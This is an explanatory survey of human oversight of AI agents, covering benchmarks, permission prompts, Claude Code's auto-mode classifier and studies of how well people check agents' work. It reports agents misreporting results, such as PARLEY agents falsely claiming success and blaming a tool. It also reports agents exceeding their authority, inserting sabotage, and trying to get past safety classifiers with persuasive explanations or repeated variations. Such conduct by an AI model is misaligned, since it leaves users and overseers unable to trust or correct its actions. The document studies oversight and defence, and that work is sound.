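These scores are now far out of date. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists several models at about 99%, including GLM-5.2 and JT-35B-Flash at 99.1%. Agents can now guide the simulated customer almost perfectly, but it is easier to guide than many real customers because it mostly uses its tools when the agent asks and gets readable results from them. A real customer might change the wrong setting, or say they had restarted the phone when they had only locked the screen. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between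 an expert and a novice, who may have a mistaken idea of how the phone works.

*τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the customer-service company that made the original benchmark, adds other difficulties, including large collections of company documents. The best score on the part with these documents had reached 37% by May 2026, according to Barres (2026). The score is low more because agents struggle to find and apply the right information than because they struggle to guide a customer.

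### Common ground

A person and an agent can share a workspace and still disagree about what is happening in it. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) describes common ground as the shared beliefs, assumptions, goals and awareness of the situation that make coordinated action possible. People build it by checking that the other person has understood and repairing misunderstandings. For example, a support agent that can't see a user's phone builds common ground by asking, "Does the status bar show a small airplane?"

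Announcing every detail would waste the other party's time. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names three considerations: the probability $q$ that the other party doesn't have a piece of information, the loss $L$ if they don't get it, and the burden $c$ of sharing it. If these combine as they do in the rule for asking questions, an agent should share the information when $qL > c$. By this rule, it should report a change of departure airport but usually not a change of font in the itinerary.

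Stated agreement is weak evidence of common ground, because a language model can repeat its partner's words without having the same plan. For example, in *PARLEY* (2026), a benchmark that pairs agents with other agents, two agents had to make their grids identical, and a checking tool reported one remaining difference. Both agents wrongly declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool.

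*Humans' ALMANAC* examines how people build common ground with each other, as a guide for agents. In each of 25 pairs, one person had a map showing a route and described the route by text message to a partner, who drew it on a map without the route. Afterwards, both people reviewed their own actions (2,987 across all pairs) and labelled their own reasoning and what they had thought the team's goal and their partner's intention were.

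In about half of the pairs, the guide could see the drawing as it progressed. In the larger part of the data, people in these pairs judged that their partner "understood and aligned" with them at 66% of actions, compared with 49% in the other pairs. But their routes were no more accurate, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.67 when the guide couldn't see the drawing. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that a feeling of mutual understanding, or a user's satisfaction with a shared screen, doesn't prove that the work is right.

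Language models were poor at inferring what the participants thought. With a shared view of the drawing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted how the person drawing saw the guide's intention 76% of the time, but how the guide saw the drawer's intention only 51% of the time. A program that always answered "understood and aligned" would have done at least as well overall, because participants in the test sessions chose that answer about 71% of the time. The models had particular trouble with people's private reasons for their own actions. An agent can't rely on the conversation alone to learn these reasons, and may have to ask.

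### Dividing the work as it changes

Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, give an agent an explicit model of what its partner is doing. The setting is a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two cooks prepare dishes and new orders arrive during play. The agent assigns a probability to each possible division of labour $d$, and updates it after every action $a$ and message $m$:

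$$P_{\text{new}}(d) \propto P_{\text{old}}(d) \times P(a \mid d, k) \times P(m \mid d).$$

Here $k$ is the state of the kitchen. The agent rescales the results to sum to 1. A division becomes more probable if it makes the partner's actions and messages more likely. A language model estimates the probability of the messages.

The agent sends a message when it is too unsure who is doing what. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one division of the work is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The threshold is 70% of the maximum entropy. With two possible divisions, the agent sends a message unless one of them has a probability above about 81%.

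Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be chopping lettuce or cooking a potato. The partner steps towards the chopping board, which is twice as likely if they are chopping lettuce. This raises the probability of lettuce to 67%, and the agent is still unsure enough to speak. The partner replies, "I'm on the potato", which they are ten times as likely to say if it is true. The odds change from 2 to 1 in favour of lettuce to 5 to 1 in favour of the potato, a probability of 83%, so the agent stops talking and starts on the lettuce.

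Talking made little difference when the agents could see the whole kitchen, because each could work out the other's task by watching. When each saw only its own side and a shared counter, the talking agent finished 18 time steps sooner on average than an otherwise identical silent one. This advantage generally grew with the number of orders. A plain language model with no such probabilities failed to finish in any condition.

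The study involved no people, and its agents could send messages without penalty and with certain delivery. Its rule for speaking depends on the agent's own uncertainty, whereas the rule for common ground depends on what the partner lacks. An agent that is sure of the plan therefore says nothing, even if its partner has misunderstood the plan. Groholski and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their agents can state who is doing what but can't ask questions, negotiate or repair a misunderstanding.

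### When a slow reply is a wrong reply

An agent can take a minute to plan a trip, but in a fast cooking game, the dish it intended to cook may already be finished by the time it decides. One solution is to split the agent into a slow part and a fast part. Groholski and colleagues describe an agent that Liu and colleagues built to coordinate with people in real time, in which a language model reasons about the partner's intentions while a reactive component carries out the moves. The reactive component can keep working while the language model reasons, although it may be following an outdated plan.

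Telephone support agents also have to handle callers who speak while the agent is thinking or talking. Sierra's *τ-Voice* gives voice agents the same tasks, tools and rules as text agents, but lets both sides speak at once. The software exchanges sound in slices of 200 milliseconds, and the caller can interrupt the agent mid-sentence. If the agent thinks for three seconds, 15 slices pass, and in that time the caller may add something or assume the call has dropped. If the caller interrupts an instruction, the agent has to keep track of how much of it the caller heard.

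Because the tasks are identical in text and voice, the benchmark can measure how much less often agents succeed when they work by voice. Barres reported in May 2026 that voice agents had, in about eight months, closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason before they answer. Text models that do reason first are harder to match, because the extra time they spend improving a reply would leave a caller waiting in silence.

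## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the harmful ones?

Many users leave every step of a task to the agent, so they see far less of its work than someone who does part of the task. They hear from it only when it requests permission to run a command, send a message or make a payment. This approval step prevents harm only if the software requests approval for the harmful action and the person refuses. If the software requests approval for a share $g$ of harmful actions, and the person refuses a share $d$ of those, the step stops $g \times d$ of them. With $g = 0.95$ and $d = 0.5$, slightly more than half of the harmful actions still go ahead. A designer can raise $g$ to 1 by requiring approval for every action, but people who face hundreds of requests may read each one less carefully, which would lower $d$.

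### The action guard in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI checks every action with an action guard before the agent carries it out. Mozannar and colleagues have developers label each type of action in advance:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The software asks the user to approve or reject the action.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. The agent goes ahead.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the particular action and decides whether the user has to approve it.

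The middle group needs a judge because clicking a button might open a menu or place an order. The judge can make mistakes in both directions, so $g$ depends on a model's judgement even when a person makes the final decision.

The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about which actions should require their approval, and no single threshold would have satisfied them all. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they considered low-risk. Two thought the number of prompts was about right, and two others preferred more prompts than necessary so that nothing important would happen without their approval. Several wanted to approve payments. Adding an item to a cart is easy to undo, so the disagreement was less about reversibility than about how much each person minded an interruption or an unwanted action.

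### How often people refuse

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than a shopping agent does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful. The figure for plans is hard to compare with it, because users may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach, but hardly anyone cares how an agent lists the files in a folder. Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

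To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

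Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

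Testers refused 15% of the harmful commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised detection from 89.0% to just 89.6%, because the testers also approved most of the harmful commands that the classifier missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention after repeated requests for permission, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Many of them must have paid little attention from the start or not understood what they were approving.

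### Testing Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in removing approval prompts. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Its results therefore need closer scrutiny than a disinterested team's would.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. People who might delete their own work, or their employer's customer records, would probably read more carefully. But to match the classifier, they would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did, and stronger motivation alone seems unlikely to close that gap.

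A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. In an earlier test of auto mode, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, so its high detection rate probably isn't the result of blocking everything. However, the two figures come from different tests and possibly different versions of the classifier.

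The choice of commands matters more, because they were "clearly dangerous" and a classifier is well suited to recognising such commands. The experiment included no actions that look ordinary but exceed what the user wanted, which are harder to catch.

The classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, compared with 86% for the testers. If auto mode encourages people to give agents longer and riskier tasks, the agents may attempt more harmful actions. But they would have to attempt almost eight times as many before the classifier let through more than reviewers like these would without auto mode.

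Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

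Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the share of them that did serious harm can differ between two modes that are equally safe. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in each mode, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they also flag 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless automatic ones, the shares are 6.3% (10 of 160) and 2.4% (10 of 420). Nothing indicates that this happened, but the percentages alone aren't enough to rule it out. People also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems.

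Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, but some of its tests included no human reviewers. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, Trajectory Labs found that no attempts to hijack an agent succeeded in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the protection.

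### Evidence from other researchers

People did better in the nearest independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a \$25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that should have been blocked. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts brought no visible gain in a session of about eleven minutes.

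Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, while a tester might approve dozens of ordinary commands before the one dangerous one. The two studies also count different things as failures. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. If that call is excluded, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

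Approval prompts for coding agents often don't make clear what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run an installation script doesn't show what the script contains. We can't tell from these reports how often approval prevents damage, because users who refuse a harmful command have no damage to report.

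Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the others. All of these figures are self-reported, and developers who know the risks may be more willing to admit that they approve actions without close review.

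Field evidence also suggests that scrutiny declines with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people didn't rise over the same months. Agents may have improved in that time, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. The study also covers finished code, which reviewers can examine at leisure, rather than actions awaiting approval.

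### How automatic review works

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user has set. The software suspends broad rules that would let almost any command through.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
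3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again and reasons in writing before it decides.

Adding the second look to the quick check cut the share of ordinary actions needlessly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

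When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, the session ends instead. These limits prevent an agent from trying variations until the classifier allows one.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Despite the results with the testers, its August announcement still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the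 ones that real customers depend on).

This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure, which describes people clicking through routine prompts. An engineer about to change a live payment system can set aside ten minutes for one decision, and a missed error there may do more harm than a great many interruptions. The advice is useful only if people can tell which changes are high-stakes and switch modes in time. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan, so users who don't change the setting get automatic review.

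### When nobody has stated the limits

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested automatic review on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority (54%). The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%. All three also blocked some legitimate actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart.

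The checkers couldn't have known most of the limits. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, and the answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files. Neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned the restriction. This was true of the limits behind 132 of the 143 forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

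| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: before → after | Permitted actions blocked: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the results during the tasks because the checkers sometimes give different decisions on the same action. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so its exact miss rate is uncertain.

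Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. But the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and a real user would probably forget some limits or not think to mention them.

The experiment included no human reviewers, but its results suggest they could supply information the classifier lacks. The user knows which files belong to a colleague, and that knowledge may first matter when a permission prompt appears. A classifier can't work this out through more reasoning, and stronger models brought no consistent improvement. The user can supply the information only if the prompt makes clear whose files the agent is about to delete.

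### Where human approval still works

People can judge a plan more easily than a single command, because a plan shows what a series of commands is for and the user can compare that with what they want. The prompt for one command in the series may show only a line of code. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, even if some rejections only express a preference. Automatic review of commands can complement human review of plans, because later commands may depart from the plan the user approved.

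People can also stop serious harm. In the worst case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), a human reviewer rejected a harmful change to public software that an agent had submitted without authorisation during a security test. The institute warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

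That reviewer was responsible for the software, hadn't asked for the change, and lost nothing by refusing it. A user clicking through permission prompts is in a very different position, because they want the task they delegated finished and each refusal delays it. The case is good evidence for independent review by a person with a stake in the result, but we can't infer much from it about routine permission prompts.

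### Designing better permission requests

One remedy is to ask users less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and a classifier flags 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If the software asks only about flagged actions, the user gets about five requests instead of 1,000, and on average nearly one in five is harmful. This uses the user's attention much better. But compared with blocking every flagged action, asking the user can only lower detection, because the user can only let flagged actions through. If users refused 54% of the harmful ones, as in Yan's model-assisted group, detection would fall from 89% to 48%. Auto mode avoids this loss by returning the block to the agent instead of asking the user, but it delays some harmless actions.

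Rules written in advance could also reduce the number of prompts. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. This group blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that reviewed every action, by about 20 percentage points, and didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing rules.

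Another approach is to rank requests by how hard the action is to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to impact, so that ordinary browsing needs only a log and a later check, while a financial transfer needs a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions where possible, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin. This makes many prompts unnecessary, because the user can correct a mistake afterwards.

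Reversibility is a poor guide to privacy, though. An assistant that reads private messages changes nothing, but nobody can make the information private again. Being easy to undo also doesn't make an action authorised. Even with the limits stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. Designers can use reversibility to decide how urgently to ask, but they need a separate test of whether the user wanted the action.

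The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. An agent that tries to delete a folder can also write a convincing explanation of why the deletion is safe. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, since they may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions when it received both the explanations and the tool results.

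But withholding tool results also removes facts that the classifier needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In tests by Yang and colleagues, nine models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when given the limits but not the tool results, and 4% when also given the tool results. As a compromise, separate software could look up a few facts, such as the job's owner and current status, and pass on only those. Auto mode already does something similar when it checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

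The same facts would help a person decide whether to approve an action. A prompt could state that a command will delete 212 files, 40 of them a colleague's, and that no backup exists. The software would have to compute this from the files rather than rely on the agent's account. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But careful people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely, so it would take a trial to show whether displaying the effects makes anyone more careful.

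Software also has to interpret the user's answer correctly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permissions. They advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A system that learned from such approvals to stop asking would leave later actions unreviewed. They also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. If a user who wants nothing deleted can only reject the current command, the agent may next propose a different one that deletes the same files. Four of the people who tried Magentic-UI similarly wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting.

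## Can people check an agent's work and stay able to do so?

An approval request covers one action, but the finished work can be wrong even if every action was harmless, so the user still has to judge the result when the agent stops. Redoing the task would defeat the purpose of delegating it, so users mostly judge the result from the answer itself and the trace of the agent's steps.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people can check an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve people for each study, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

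| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The mistakes were small but changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many errors people prevented.

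### What a trace should show

Participants found the full trace repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter summaries:

- A flowchart shows the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explains the answer in a short text, with links from key phrases to screenshots.
- A specification lists what the answer must satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent met. It also lists the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership won't bring guests.

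In the second study, participants used each summary to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three questions, so the specification's questions may have been easier. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Half the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

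That is a judgement about the plan, and a sensible plan can still go wrong in execution. "Find the youth price, then compare the totals" is a good way to assess aquarium passes, and still looks like one if the agent has made up the youth price. A flowchart shows the steps but hides the details where such errors occur.

A process that looks reasonable is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers usually have one too. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a user's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 72%.

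Other participants trusted wrong answers because there was evidence on the screen, although they didn't always look at all of it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. A summary supplied by the agent can strengthen this bias by directing attention to the facts the agent used and away from those it missed. Participants particularly valued the specification's assumptions, which showed where the agent could have chosen differently. But some felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries.

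### Faster checking without better detection

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification directly to the full trace and its screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

The study reports its results as effect sizes. An effect size expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. Hedges' $g$ also includes a correction for small samples:

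$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4n - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average for each interface, $s$ is the standard deviation across both groups, and $n$ is the total number of results. For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.64 with the original trace and 4.82 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 1.34, so the difference was 0.88 standard deviations. The correction for 22 judgements reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (For overall accuracy, the researchers used a variant of the formula for paired data.)

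| Measure | Original trace | New interface | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which they had rejected with the original trace. So the new interface didn't help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Its ticks may be partly responsible, because they appeared even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

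The study had twelve participants, so all of these estimates are imprecise. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain, so the study hasn't shown that the design makes no difference. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if each judgement came from a different person. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference that would appear in ordinary use.

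### Checking the right thing

In a larger experiment, people often missed defects that automatic checks didn't catch. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

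They hadn't simply skipped the checking:

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The person did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| They examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| They produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest drop came when people had to decide what to check. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work would not reliably reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

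People who knew Python better fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

People may do even worse when an agent hides what it has done. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

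### When the user's standard changes

A user may also change their mind about what counts as correct. In the first Microsoft study, one participant asked for all the tuna recipes, noticed that the agent had found only five of six, and decided that was good enough. Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, or wanted a different format after seeing the output. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. They could not have made that choice before they knew that prices varied.

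Some of these changes are real discoveries about what a person wants and others excuse a flawed result, and an observer can't always tell the difference. The agent's choices also shape the standard. At a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI assumed that visitors were Washington residents, but at the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box, it assumed they weren't. It chose the easiest option both times, and only two participants noticed the assumption at the aquarium. Writing down the important requirements before seeing the answer would make it easier to notice when the standard has slipped.

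### The irony of automation

People may also become less able to catch errors as agents take over more of the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a similar point about industrial plants, arguing that automation can expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them. The machine does the routine work and leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator therefore gets less practice, but still has to step in when the situation is unusual and probably urgent.

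Leaving work to an agent can weaken a person's skill and their situation awareness, which is their perception and understanding of what is currently happening. An accountant who leaves the monthly accounts to an agent may not know that a supplier changed its invoices last week, but can find out by reading the records. Skill is harder to recover. After two years, the same accountant might read every record and no longer recognise a suspicious entry.

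Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony applies especially strongly to LLM agents, because overseeing them makes people worse at oversight. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is right if it passes its tests. They then spend less time looking for evidence and working through problems, which weakens their judgement and makes their next review worse. Careless approvals may also end up in training data and make later agents harder to review.

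The argument is weakest in claiming that *overseeing* an agent erodes people's skills, because much of the evidence concerns people who hand over a task and stop practising it. Someone who reviews an agent's work closely still has to reason about the subject, and might keep more of their skill than someone who only glances at the result. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare careful reviewers, careless reviewers and people who still do the work themselves.

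### What researchers have measured with language models

The best evidence on skill comes from a study of learning, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Anthropic reports that the group with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need for checking an agent's code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The study shows that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, but not that it makes experts lose one they already have.

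*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after access to a simulated assistant. People asked for help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. This doesn't prove that asking caused the decline, because the people who asked may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later results. The experiment also measured only short-term effects.

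Attention may fade within a single session. In the Python experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly. They fixed 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues consider the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

AI also helps some people learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI. The survey relied on self-reports, not test scores. Both findings could be true, since a developer can take on more kinds of work and understand each of them less well.

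None of these studies followed experienced people through months of supervising LLM agents and then tested them without AI. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of expertise comes largely from other kinds of automation, including a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. A similar loss is reasonable to expect with LLM agents, but no one knows how large it would be or how quickly it would happen.

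### Remedies, and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, some for developers to build into the product and others for the organisations that use it.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records their own answer before seeing the agent's |
| Better-designed decisions | The user reviews a finished unit of work as a whole, not fifty separate actions |
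| Monitoring of reviewers | Software checks whether reviews get shorter as the work gets more complex |
| Training and practice | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload limits | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks or work in shifts |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work |

The paper doesn't test these remedies. Earlier experiments give some support for friction, since making people think before accepting an AI's recommendation reduced their overreliance. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them do this, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

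The Python experiment comes closest to testing feedback on missed errors. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects. Because everyone received the feedback, practice could explain some of the gain. One participant said the feedback made them suspect traps, and that suspicion might fade in ordinary work, where most results are fine.

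Monitoring reviewers reduces their privacy, and they may learn to score well without checking properly. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably showed whether someone had caught a defect. Planting known errors directly tests whether reviewers catch them. Airport security already does this with X-ray images, and Anthropic did something similar with a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 testers.

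Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections:

- *People will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for people to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The Python experiment gives the objection little support, because frequent users of agents fixed no more defects than others.
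- *Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but warn that explanations can increase unjustified trust and that no interface gives a tired reviewer a break. The third Microsoft study is a small example of an interface that raised confidence without improving detection.
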